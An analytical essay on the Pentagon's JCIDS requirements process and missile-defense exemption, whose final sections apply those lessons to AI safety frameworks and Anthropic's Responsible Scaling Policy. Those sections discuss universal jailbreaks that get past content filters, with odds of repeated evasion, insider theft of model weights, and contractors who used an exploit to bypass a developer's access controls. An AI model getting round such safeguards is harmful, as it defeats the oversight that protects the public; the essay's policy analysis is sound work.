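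Starting from a capability gap was meant to keep the options open. If the Army reports that it cannot watch a mountain road at night, another service's aircraft might be able to watch it, whereas a request for a new drone leaves only the question of which drone to buy. JCIDS sometimes worked as intended. When the Navy proposed a precision landing system for its new aircraft carriers, the board in charge noticed that the Air Force had a similar need and decided that one proposal could cover both.

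### The 2008 audit

GAO spent from May 2007 to August 2008 checking whether such cases were typical. Its auditors found 203 documents in the Joint Staff's database that had been submitted since 2003 and were important enough to need the council's approval. Of these, 90 were initial capabilities documents and 113 capability development documents. The auditors also interviewed officials, sent questionnaires to the specialist boards, and compared the cost of major weapon programs with the money available.

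Individual services had sponsored 60 of the 90 initial proposals. Combatant commands had sponsored 12, the Joint Staff eight, the specialist boards three, and other defense agencies seven. Much of the imbalance came from differences in staffing. Army and Air Force officials told GAO that they had several hundred people working on capability planning, while most of the boards had 12 or fewer. The assessment behind a proposal could cost several million dollars and take several staff-years, so boards that small could do little more than read the services' proposals. Some board members said they lacked the expertise to judge whether a proposal was technically feasible or what it would cost.

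The Pentagon replied that many of the services' proposals responded to gaps the combatant commands had identified, and GAO agreed that some did. This is a reasonable objection to the count, because the organization that writes a proposal may not be the one that noticed the need. But officials at several commands said that the needs on their annual priority lists did not usually become JCIDS proposals, and that they had to find a service with a similar need to get anything done. The commands also wanted to carry out their current operational plans, while the services planned for the medium and long term and tended to ask for the next generation of whatever they already had.

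Of the 203 documents, the council had validated 140, 57 were still under review, and six were inactive. GAO listed none as rejected. The council's staff returned some proposals because the analysis was too thin or because reviewers had technical concerns, and the sponsors usually revised and resubmitted them. The six inactive documents were ones that sponsors had not resubmitted. GAO's figures fit two explanations for the high approval rate. One is that reviewers sent back weak proposals until they were good enough. The other, less charitable one comes from Mark Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel and former Pentagon official, who says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* that the vice chiefs in effect told one another, "We'll support your requirements if you support our requirements."

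The lack of any ranking is better evidence of failure than the approval rate. JCIDS officials told GAO that they did not prioritize proposals across different missions and made trade-offs only within a proposal. For example, the Navy wanted a fast ship to carry troops and supplies into shallow waters, and special operations forces asked for it to be able to land a V-22, a large aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. This would have required a major redesign and delayed the ship by several years, so the council agreed that the need was valid, approved the ship without the feature, and asked for a study. The council had no procedure for deciding whether the ship itself mattered more than, for example, a new radio.

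A proposal was hard to stop once the council had validated it. GAO had found that 80 percent of the programs it studied reached the start of system development without a previous major review. By then the sponsoring service had a budget and supporters for the program.

The council took an average of 319 days to validate an initial capabilities document and 242 days to validate a capability development document. Sponsors could spend a year or more preparing a proposal before that. The averages exclude documents still under review, which had already waited 433 and 476 days on average, so including them once they were finished would raise the averages.

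Slow reviews encouraged people to avoid the system. The Army bought a $2 billion satellite communications network for troops in Iraq and Afghanistan outside the normal process. The troops got better communications, but the program didn't get the oversight usually required for one its size. In 2005 the Pentagon had opened a separate route for urgent wartime needs, but GAO considered this need only near-term, and near-term needs still had to go through JCIDS.

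### Whether JCIDS caused the overload

The audit found that the cost of finishing the Pentagon's major weapon programs rose from about four times the annual funding for research, development and procurement in fiscal 2000 to almost six times in fiscal 2007. GAO's yearly data show a different sequence from the one we would expect if JCIDS had overloaded the budget, though that conclusion is easy to draw because the audit also found that the council approved virtually everything. The last column divides the remaining cost by the annual funding.

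| Fiscal year | Remaining cost ($ billion) | Annual funding ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 403 | 94 | 4.3 |
| 2001 | 338 | 104 | 3.3 |
| 2002 | 367 | 111 | 3.3 |
| 2003 | 716 | 137 | 5.2 |
| 2004 | 780 | 148 | 5.3 |
| 2005 | 910 | 165 | 5.5 |
| 2006 | 998 | 157 | 6.4 |
| 2007 | 927 | 160 | 5.8 |

The remaining cost almost doubled between fiscal 2002 and fiscal 2003, and that one year accounts for about three quarters of the rise in the ratio from 2002 to 2007. Proposals that went through JCIDS cannot explain the jump. GAO marks fiscal 2004 as the start of JCIDS implementation. The earliest proposals in its sample date from July 2003, less than three months before fiscal 2003 ended, and validating a typical proposal took most of a year.

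They could have contributed to the slower rise afterwards, from 5.2 to 5.8 with a peak of 6.4. The number of major programs grew from 77 to 93 after JCIDS began. But remaining costs also rise when existing programs cost more than planned, and JCIDS inherited many programs from the older system. Nobody can say what the ratio would have been if the Pentagon had kept that system. The data support the narrower conclusion that the overload began before JCIDS and continued under it.

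The Pentagon replied to the audit that JCIDS had never been its primary means of setting priorities, since the budget process, the acquisition system and the commands' own lists all contributed. GAO answered that the Pentagon had established JCIDS as its principal process for identifying and prioritizing joint needs, and that the other processes were poorly connected to it. On the Pentagon's account, validation meant only that a need was real, and someone else would decide whether the country could afford to meet it. This division of labor is workable if the later decision is still open, but GAO's evidence about programs gathering budgets and supporters suggests that it often was not.

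### Measuring the delay

Congress tried to speed up the process through the defense act for fiscal 2017, which limited the council to requirements that affected more than one military department or were critical to making their systems work together. Each department would validate its other requirements itself. The Joint Staff put the change into effect in November 2018, and GAO then looked for evidence that it had helped.

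GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2021) reports that the Joint Staff did not have reliable data on how many programs had completed the revised process or how long they had taken. Its guidance allowed 103 days for a review, but that number was not based on evidence. GAO chose 12 documents from the three military departments and compared the Joint Staff's records with the sponsors' own. A sponsor withdrew one, and none of the other 11 had finished within 103 days according to either set of records. The average for the 11 was about 498 days in the Joint Staff's database and about 216 days in the sponsors' records. One document took 1,354 days according to the Joint Staff and 143 according to its sponsor. The sample was too small to represent the whole system, but it showed that the people running JCIDS could not tell whether their reform had worked.

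The following year, Mansouri, McGrath and colleagues (2022) produced a longer estimate in *Report on Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System*. They worked at the Acquisition Innovation Research Center and were advising the Pentagon on how to speed up the process. Using the dates of 20 Navy documents, they modeled how long it took to prepare and validate an initial document followed by a development document, and found an average of 852 days. In their simulation, merging the two into one document with a later update cut this to 444 days, and a faster procedure borrowed from special operations forces cut it to 309. The dates came from the same Joint Staff database that GAO had found unreliable. The documents were classified, so the researchers also could not tell whether the slow ones were simply more complicated.

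In February 2025, the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, published *Required to Fail*, in which defense analysts Patt and Greenwalt called for the government to abolish JCIDS. They wrote that validating requirements took more than 800 days and complained that talented officers spent their days "debating section headers and formatting". According to Defense News' *Burn it down experts urge ditching sluggish Pentagon arms process* (2025), they had concluded that JCIDS was beyond repair after at least ten failed attempts at reform.

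The Hudson figure is close to the 852 days that Mansouri and colleagues reported for two documents in sequence. It is not directly comparable with GAO's eight to ten months, which covered one document. GAO's 2008 averages for the two documents add up to 561 days, excluding the sponsor's preparation time. The difference between 561 and 852 days may reflect that preparation, the Navy's habits or bad data, so it does not establish that JCIDS became slower.

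There were also reasons to keep some kind of joint review. Mansouri and colleagues describe how Army and Marine forces struggled to communicate during the second battle of Fallujah, Iraq, in late 2004. The Army used radios, the Marines relied mainly on internet chat, and the two changed their frequencies and codes in different ways. A service that chooses its equipment alone has little reason to notice such a problem. In its 2008 reply to GAO, the Pentagon argued that the many stages of JCIDS gave the combatant commands time to check that a document stated their needs correctly. Sponsors told GAO in 2021 that they cared more about the quality of a document than about quick approval. This evidence supports having someone check how weapons will work together, but it is weaker support for JCIDS itself, because GAO had found in 2008 that the reviews did little to promote joint solutions.

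### Abolition and replacement

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS in a memo dated August 20, 2025. Bertuca (2025) made the order public two days later in *Pentagon kills JCIDS in sweeping reform*. The version the Pentagon posted, Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), is dated November 7, 2025. The department had begun using the name "Department of War" in September.

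The memo tells the council to stop validating individual services' requirements as far as the law allows. Instead, the council draws up a yearly ranked list of "key operational problems" facing the joint force, along with the capability gaps behind them. A new board, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, picks problems from the top of the list and recommends how to spend a reserve fund on them. The Pentagon holds this money back from the services' budgets, beginning with the fiscal 2027 cycle. A separate group of engineers works with companies to test possible solutions. When the law still requires joint approval of a document, the Joint Staff must finish its review within 15 days, with one round of comments.

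Ranking problems and attaching money to the ranking deals directly with the fault that GAO considered most serious. To reduce the services' dominance, GAO also wanted to move staff and influence from the services to the joint organizations, but the 2025 memo gives the services authority over their own requirements. The new board can order a service to change or cancel a requirement, but only by exception. The 15-day limit also excludes the time a service spends on its own reviews, and under the memo, the services only have to look for ways to shorten those reviews.

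Officials and analysts broadly welcomed the change. Admiral Christopher Grady, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, expected it to speed up the requirements process, but warned that this would have little value unless the Pentagon also reformed how it buys weapons. Gunzinger called the new arrangement clearly better than JCIDS. He worried mainly that the office that writes the National Defense Strategy had no stated role in it, so budget officials might choose solutions without enough attention to strategy. *Department of War Acquisitions & the Integration of Requirement Readiness Levels*, a thesis by Mannino and Smith (2026), says that older processes such as JCIDS also lacked a formal way for experience in the field to change a requirement quickly.

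Bertuca (2026) reports in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* that the Pentagon had formally put a detailed replacement for the system into effect by the end of January 2026. Weapons take years to develop, so the early results will mostly be about how quickly documents move, and it will take much longer to find out whether the forces get better equipment.

### Faults of the idea and faults of the institution

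Most of JCIDS's problems could have occurred under any planning method. The services had also dominated the threat-based system that preceded it. A dozen reviewers will struggle to check the work of several hundred people, and an unreliable database will cause problems, whether proposals start from a threat or a capability gap.

It is harder to say what caused the lack of ranking. Johnson objected that under capabilities-based planning, planners have no definite enemy and so cannot tell when a weapon is good enough. GAO found a similar problem in JCIDS, which generally lacked criteria for identifying capability gaps or comparing them. Without such criteria, a sponsor can nearly always find something that the forces do not do well enough. A few years before the audit, U.S. Pacific Command had partly addressed this problem by working with the Institute for Defense Analyses to link each capability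 it requested to a task in its own operational plans.

Davis's method was to test options across many circumstances and then compare them within a budget. JCIDS adopted his starting point without the comparison, so its record is a poor test of his full method, but it is good evidence that an institution can adopt the vocabulary of capabilities and skip the difficult choices. The Pentagon's complaints in 2025 were that JCIDS was slow and poorly connected to budgets, and the replacement still begins with problems and gaps, so the decision to abolish JCIDS is weak evidence against planning by capability.

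### Questions for AI safety frameworks

An AI developer that tests its own model is in much the same position as a military service that wrote the assessment for its own weapon. Each has the staff and technical knowledge, and each benefits from a favorable result. The specialist boards provided a kind of outside review, which is the obvious remedy, but they had little effect because they were small and could only make recommendations. An outside evaluator who receives only a developer's finished report is in a similar position. An evaluator could do much more with access to the model, enough time and computing power to run new tests, and some say over the release.

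If a developer has released every model it assessed, its engineers may be careful or its test may be undemanding. The council's 140 approvals are ambiguous in the same way. Developers can add safeguards to a model that does badly and test it again, which is a good way to pass if the safeguards work. Some JCIDS proposals were sent back because their supporting analysis was too thin, and rewriting the justification is a much less convincing way to pass. A developer's record would be easier to judge if it listed the models the developer had delayed, restricted or changed because of a test, and described the changes.

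Ranking matters less for an AI release than for a weapons budget, because each risk threshold has to hold separately, and a developer should not offset a serious biological risk with a low cybersecurity risk. But safety staff and computing time are limited, and a developer that handles each kind of risk case by case, as JCIDS handled proposals, has no way to decide where another month of work would do the most good. An estimate of expected harm like that of Anterola and colleagues would give the developer a rough common scale.

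Review also has to keep pace with the models. A late review at the Pentagon delays a useful weapon, and the Army's satellite network shows how people respond when they need something sooner. At an AI company, a late review either delays a product or ends after the release, when some of the harm may already have happened. A short deadline will not help if the tests take longer, as the unmet 103-day target showed. A company that publishes the length of its safety testing should also state when it started and stopped counting, since two offices in the same department could record 143 days and 1,354 days for one document.

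## Missile defense bought without a fixed threat

Missile defense was an exception to JCIDS. Rumsfeld exempted it from the ordinary requirements process in January 2002, before JCIDS existed, and the Pentagon did not substantially tighten the arrangement until 2020. The new Missile Defense Agency could build what the available technology allowed, put it into service early and improve it in steps. The largest part of its first fielded system was Ground-based Midcourse Defense, a set of interceptor rockets in Alaska and California. Each rocket releases a "kill vehicle" that destroys a warhead in space by colliding with it.

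### The 2002 directive

Pete Aldridge, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, laid out the choice for Rumsfeld in a November 2001 note, which the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Missile Defense Roles and Responsibilities* (2022) reproduces. Under the ordinary process, the services and the Joint Staff would set firm requirements for performance "against a specified threat", and the Joint Requirements Oversight Council would have to approve them. Aldridge thought this worked for a fighter jet but less well for a network of radars, satellites and interceptors. He proposed that the developers instead report what they could provide "against a variety of threats", and that senior officials then decide whether it was worth deploying.

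The Joint Staff formally objected, and the Army also wanted to keep the ordinary process. The Air Force supported the plan but thought the agency could be just as flexible with requirements the council had approved. Rumsfeld sided with Aldridge. In a directive of January 2, 2002, Rumsfeld called for "a capability-based requirements process", canceled the services' existing requirements documents for missile defense, and told the agency's director to set up a process for initial capability standards. The agency developing the program was therefore also in charge of its standards.

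### The case for an early, partial defense

Six months earlier, the program's director, Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, had complained that the National Missile Defense program of the 1990s had too little money for research, operated under "rigid military requirements", and had to produce a system that would work almost perfectly from the start (Kadish 2001). Future threats were also hard to predict. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2003) counted at least 25 countries that had, or were acquiring, missiles able to carry nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A requirement written around one of these threats might be out of date before engineers could meet it.

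Rumsfeld added that nobody should wait for a perfect defense. The Arms Control Association's *BMDO Renamed 'Missile Defense Agency'* quotes him as saying that if people had applied that standard to aviation, "we wouldn't be flying in airplanes today." This is a good argument for accepting a known failure rate, but the agency would have only a handful of tests from which to estimate one, while airlines have records of a vast number of flights.

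The agency planned to work in two-year blocks. Government Executive's *Shield of Dreams* (2005) compares this to software companies regularly releasing new versions of an operating system. At the start of each block, planners looked at which technologies were ready and sketched several possible systems. They compared how much territory each could defend and how likely each was to destroy a missile, then chose one that fitted the budget and schedule. The armed forces accepted the best system the developer could deliver and expected later blocks to improve it.

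GAO approved of much of this, because many earlier programs had run late and over budget when the services insisted on unrealistic requirements. It wrote that the approach eliminated any gap between what the customer needed and what the developer could supply. But the gap disappears partly by definition, because a developer can't fall short of a requirement that is defined as whatever it can deliver.

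### Fielding before testing

In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding a missile defense in 2004. The Missile Defense Agency's draft plan recommended using only technology that had already worked in realistic conditions, with exceptions where the benefit justified the risk. To meet the date, the agency included parts that were not yet ready. Its new booster rocket was about 18 months behind schedule by its first flight test and veered off course in its second. The agency then authorized two new booster contracts, but by April 2003 it had not flown any booster in the form it planned to field. It also had no plans to use its main radar in Alaska in a flight test. Officials told GAO that they could not follow the draft plan and still meet the deadline, but expected to follow it in the next development block.

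The president's deadline caused the rush, and a program with a fixed requirement could have faced the same pressure. But its officials would have had to admit that the system did not meet the requirement, or openly waive it. The 2002 directive let officials field what they had without doing either.

By April 2004 the interceptors had hit their targets in five of eight attempts, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004), which called the test conditions repetitive and scripted. In the first seven tests, according to Lewis and Grego's *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (2021), every interceptor carried a prototype kill vehicle and took off from the same site between 2:22 and 4:39 in the afternoon. No part of the system had flown in the form the Missile Defense Agency was about to field. The agency still predicted "with confidence" that the system would protect the whole United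 States against a limited attack from Northeast Asia. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied in *Technical Realities* (2004) that the system would have "no demonstrated defensive capability".

GAO recommended independent, realistic testing of every block. The Pentagon refused, saying that the law required such tests only before full-rate production and that it was already adding realistic elements to its development tests. GAO answered that, under the capability-based structure, the Pentagon might never decide to begin full-rate production. The Missile Defense Agency was acting on most of the flight-test recommendations from the Pentagon's own test office, but GAO's separate report *Missile Defense* (February 2004) found that the agency would not finish many of them before the system went on alert.

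GAO confirmed in March 2005 that the agency had put its first interceptors in their silos by the end of September 2004. Meanwhile, the planned cost of the first block had risen from $6.24 billion to $7.36 billion in a year, and the number of ship-based interceptors in it had fallen from 20 to nine. GAO noted in 2006 that the agency's director could decide when a change in cost was large enough to report to Congress.

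### The interceptors' later record

The agency kept building interceptors while still developing them, and found a design problem in a new variant after production had begun. GAO's 2012 audit, *Missile Defense*, reports that the cost of the flight tests needed to confirm the variant's capability rose from $236 million to about $1 billion, and that interceptors already in the field might need refitting. GAO expected more such problems as long as the agency developed and produced weapons at the same time.

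After the missile defense system failed three consecutive tests, Congress used the fiscal 2013 defense act to demand a plan to fix it. By then, 30 interceptors were in silos. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon responded seven months late and did not explain what effect, if any, its fixes had had.

The interceptors first hit a target representing an intercontinental missile on May 30, 2017, more than 12 years after the first of them went on alert. Vice Admiral Jim Syring, then the agency's director, said the test replicated a real threat, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. On March 25, 2019, the agency fired two interceptors at one target for the first time and hit it, according to Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*.

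Supporters often cite a better record for missile defense as a whole. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* lists 59 hits in 74 attempts since 2001, but this total combines the ground-based interceptors with two systems for shorter-range missiles, the ship-based Aegis and the Army's THAAD. Both have since faced Iranian missiles in combat, and the test office says THAAD demonstrated its capability there. The agency ran all three programs under the same exemption, so the exemption alone cannot explain the trouble with the ground-based interceptors.

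Attempts to replace them have also gone badly. The agency canceled a redesigned kill vehicle after its cost had more than tripled. Experts inside and outside the program had repeatedly warned of problems (Defense Daily, *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled*). In June 2024, GAO criticized the plan for the next replacement because it again overlapped design with production (Defense Daily, 2024, *GAO Says NGI Plan With Overlapping Design And Production Adds Risk*). Motor problems delayed that interceptor by 18 months, and it had still not reached its design review in August 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*).

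### Judging when the system is good enough

The agency measured its first block partly by its probability of destroying an attacking missile. GAO objected that the agency's published goals left out the assumptions behind that probability, such as the number and type of decoys the enemy would use. Decoys are objects that look like warheads to the defender's sensors.

A simple example with invented odds shows how much this matters. Suppose an interceptor destroys the object it aims at 60 percent of the time, and commanders fire four at each object. The chance that at least one hits is

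1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97

The United States has 44 interceptors, enough to fire four at each of 11 objects. If each enemy missile carries one warhead and no decoys, the defense can handle 11 missiles. If each missile also releases three convincing decoys, it takes 16 interceptors to engage all four objects, and the defense can handle only two missiles. The agency could report a 97 percent chance of destroying each warhead in both cases. That figure assumes that the four interceptors fail independently, which would be wrong if they shared a design fault.

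The agency did use a reference threat when it had to decide whether a flaw was acceptable. In June 2003 the steering system of an Aegis interceptor failed in a flight test. Officials did not expect to change the design for the first five missiles, and told GAO that the missiles' performance was adequate for "Block 2004 threats" even with reduced steering. They may have been right, but outsiders could not check this without knowing what those threats were.

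### North Korea as the unwritten requirement

Those threats were largely known. The system due in September 2004 was to protect the United States against missiles from Northeast Asia, and the completed first block, due by the end of 2005, was to add protection against missiles from the Middle East. Burns (2017), in *US plans first test of ICBM intercept, with North Korea on mind*, describes the system as designed with a potential North Korean missile in mind. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) explains that the United States built only 44 interceptors because it meant them to stop attacks from countries such as North Korea and Iran, not from Russia or China.

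The agency probably needed some such assumption. A planner can learn from the technology how well one interceptor works, but the choice between 20, 44 and 400 interceptors depends on how many missiles might arrive. Missile defense planners avoided the problem Johnson described, of not knowing when to stop, because they had North Korea in mind. Under the 2002 exemption, they did not have to write that threat down, agree on it with the Joint Staff, or test the system against it.

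It is also easy to leave an assumption unrevised when it isn't written down. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has warned since fiscal 2021 that adversaries are developing missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency develops targets and computer models to represent them. The office's fiscal 2025 report, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, describes the ground-based system as able to stop "a small number" of missiles that use "simple countermeasures" if all the supporting sensors are working. That year's main flight test of homeland defense ended in a simulated interception.

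### Later reforms

In 2020 the Pentagon tightened its oversight of the Missile Defense Agency. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2021) reports that an under secretary, instead of the agency's director, now decides whether a major program can move to its next phase. The agency must also get independent cost estimates, and the commands that would use the weapons have more say over requirements. By then the Pentagon had spent more than $174 billion on missile defense of all kinds since 2002.

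GAO still objected that the agency was setting its own detailed requirements, which could lead to expensive redesigns. The Pentagon rejected all three of GAO's recommendations, but the Joint Staff soon created a process that satisfied the first. In March 2023 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which Rumsfeld had bypassed, approved a list of priorities for missile defense. The other two recommendations were still open in June 2026.

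The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, by contrast, called in 2022 for the Pentagon to restore the agency's original powers, including the power to set performance requirements without the council, because it believes independent organizations innovate faster. The 2004 fielding supports the claim about speed, but the years of testing trouble that followed suggest that some of the time saved was lost later.

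### AI safeguards with no stated attacker

An AI developer that calls its safeguards adequate without saying which attackers they are meant to stop leaves outsiders in GAO's position in 2004. Suppose a filter blocks 95 percent of attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model. If each attempt is independent, a curious user who tries twice has about a 10 percent chance of success, while someone who tries 50 different approaches has about a 92 percent chance. Real attempts are not independent, because the developer may close an account after several suspicious requests and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. Whether 95 percent is good enough therefore depends on the attacker's skill, time and number of accounts.

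The test office's description of the ground-based interceptors is a useful model because it includes the size of the attack, the countermeasures and the conditions for success. An AI developer could similarly state that its safeguards stop a person with no training in biology who has one account, two weeks and the evasion techniques already published online, as long as the monitoring system is running. An outside tester with those resources could try to disprove this.

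A developer might reasonably worry that a detailed description would help attackers, just as knowing which decoys an interceptor can recognize would help an enemy. The test office handles this by publishing a summary and putting further details in a classified report. A developer could similarly publish a general profile of the attacker and give the full version to its outside evaluators.

But any such profile will go out of date. The test office wants the missile agency to use targets whose features testers can vary quickly. Testers of an AI model could likewise give the attacker more time and more accounts until the safeguards fail, and repeat the test when new evasion techniques appear.

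The timing of the tests also matters. The Pentagon tied realistic testing to full-rate production, so it could put interceptors on alert without that testing. A developer that leaves its hardest tests until a model's general release could likewise run the model for months without them, as a limited preview or an internal tool. Tying the tests to the first use that could cause serious harm would prevent this.

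## Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons thresholds: which attacker is assumed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in September 2023. The thresholds depend on both what a model can do and who would be using it, and Anthropic describes the attackers it has in mind. It has revised the policy several times, and some revisions changed which attackers count and therefore the protection required for the same models.

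### The two thresholds

In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reaches the higher threshold if it can substantially help "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". As a working definition, Anthropic asked whether the model could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team.

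Whether a model meets either definition depends on the attacker's expertise as well as the model's capabilities. A model that clearly explains standard laboratory techniques might help an engineering graduate a great deal but barely help a working virologist. Another model might offer design ideas that only a virologist could use, so it could reach the higher threshold without reaching the lower one.

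For the lower threshold, Anthropic also assumes that the attackers have funding, full access to the model and up to a year, but no specialized expertise at the start. It compares what they could achieve using the model with what they could have achieved using the online resources of 2023. Fixing the comparison date prevents a new model from seeming harmless merely because rival models have become equally helpful. Anthropic admits that the comparison is hard to make in practice, since an experimenter today cannot easily give a control group the internet of 2023. OpenAI also assumes a novice attacker in its biology threshold.

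### How the wording changed

Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It revised the higher threshold again in version 3.3 on May 26. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, did not change either weapons threshold.

| Version | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Helps people with basic technical training; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps state programs with moderate resources and expert teams; the same four kinds of weapon |
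| 3.0 (February 2026) | Helps the same people; chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Helps threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources; damage far beyond that of covid-19 |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Same as 3.0 | Lets a well-resourced team do without one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists; damage comparable to covid-19 or worse |

In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic says it concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can speed up work on them much more than work on nuclear or radiological weapons, where attackers mainly struggle to get the materials. Anthropic could make this judgment about what holds attackers back without testing a model.

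The higher threshold now covers more weapons, because a weapon has to be only about as damaging as covid-19 to count, but it requires more of the model. In version 2.2, Anthropic also counted a model that greatly sped up existing processes or lowered technical barriers. Now the model has to replace scarce specialists across the whole project, from design to use. Suppose a model cuts a skilled team's work from four years to one, but the team still has to recruit a leading specialist. That model might well have reached the 2025 threshold, but it falls short of the current one.

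In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the replacement of specialists as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He also expects AI companies to revise a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and thinks they should need much stronger grounds to change a rule just before they have to apply it. Anthropic explained the May revision only by saying the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". The revision took effect two weeks before the company announced Claude Mythos 5, which it placed below the higher threshold. The timing does not show why Anthropic changed the wording, but the company could answer suspicions about its motive by assessing Mythos 5 under both versions and publishing the results.

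Anthropic also changed the protection it promised. Under version 2.2, a model at the lower threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, and Anthropic expected a model at the higher threshold to need the stronger ASL-4 safeguards. Since version 3.0, it has promised protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 for the higher threshold, applied to a wider range of uses. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model. Meeting that standard would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels.

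Anthropic says it can't commit to that level alone, because if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic therefore thinks the industry should be able to stop stronger attackers than those it has committed to stopping by itself.

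### The insider amendment

The ASL-3 security standard has a separate list of attackers who might try to steal the model's weights. In version 2.2, the list covers criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, Anthropic's employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It leaves out states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with similar resources. Anthropic reasoned that a model needing only ASL-3 would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. A government with its own weapons experts gains little by stealing a model that is useful mainly to beginners.

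Until May 14, 2025, the only employees Anthropic explicitly left out were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 left out all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic (2026) calls this change "a minor revision" in its list of past versions.

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An employee with that access counts as sophisticated even without any special skill at theft. After the amendment, the assumed attackers therefore no longer include the employees who were best placed to copy the weights.

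Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking that its biological and chemical risk did not require protection against employees who could steal a model's weights. First, the danger it associated with the lower threshold came from large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests, than through theft. Second, it argued that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much.

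Eight days after the amendment, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly weakened the requirement just before having to meet it.

Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks is plausible, since thousands of people can look for one from home. Its argument about the number of employees is weaker, because a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model. If, to use invented numbers, 200 employees had access and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of a leak would be about 2 percent a year. That may be lower than the chance of a serious jailbreak, but the company can fix a jailbreak and cannot recall published weights. Anthropic could reasonably have argued that staff need access to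 do their work and that stopping all of them from misusing it would be very expensive, but the argument it published was about risk rather than cost.

The new wording changed only which attackers the security had to stop. Opus 4's capabilities and the lower threshold stayed the same. Anthropic still used the exclusion in February 2026, when it wrote that most attackers would find the weights difficult to steal, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". In August, it disclosed that a few contractors had used an exploit to get unrestricted access to a powerful model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. Nobody stole weights, but the incident shows that people working for a developer sometimes bypass its controls.

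### The evidence about novices

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of threat, the company describes who might attack and how, presents the evidence about its models, lists the safeguards, and rates the remaining risk. In the February 2026 report, the section on known weapons begins with individuals or small groups of modest means who want to commit mass murder. Anthropic prioritizes biological weapons that could start a pandemic. It thinks chemical attackers would have to carry out many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, which would give the authorities chances to detect them.

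The most direct evidence in that section is a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
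| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the level that would call for ASL-3. If we take the control group's 25 percent as exact, the range for Opus 4 runs from 2.0 to 3.0 times, so the trial could not establish whether the model was above or below that level. Every participant's plan also contained failures serious enough to stop it from working. Under the policy at the time, Anthropic had to treat a model as past a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Anthropic describes its decision to use ASL-3 for Opus 4 as precautionary.

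Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. It reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might need only the lighter protections. This is reasonable for choosing safeguards, since Opus 4.6 was going to get the stronger set anyway, but it leaves more doubt about how much risk remains. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how skilled real attackers are, how much hands-on experience matters, and how well safe test tasks represent dangerous ones. It rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

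That rating relies on filters that check conversations in real time and block dangerous biological information. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 of them take part in an average month. Some customers can use the models without the filters. One life sciences company has up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other users are exempt, and people with security clearances can use a government version.

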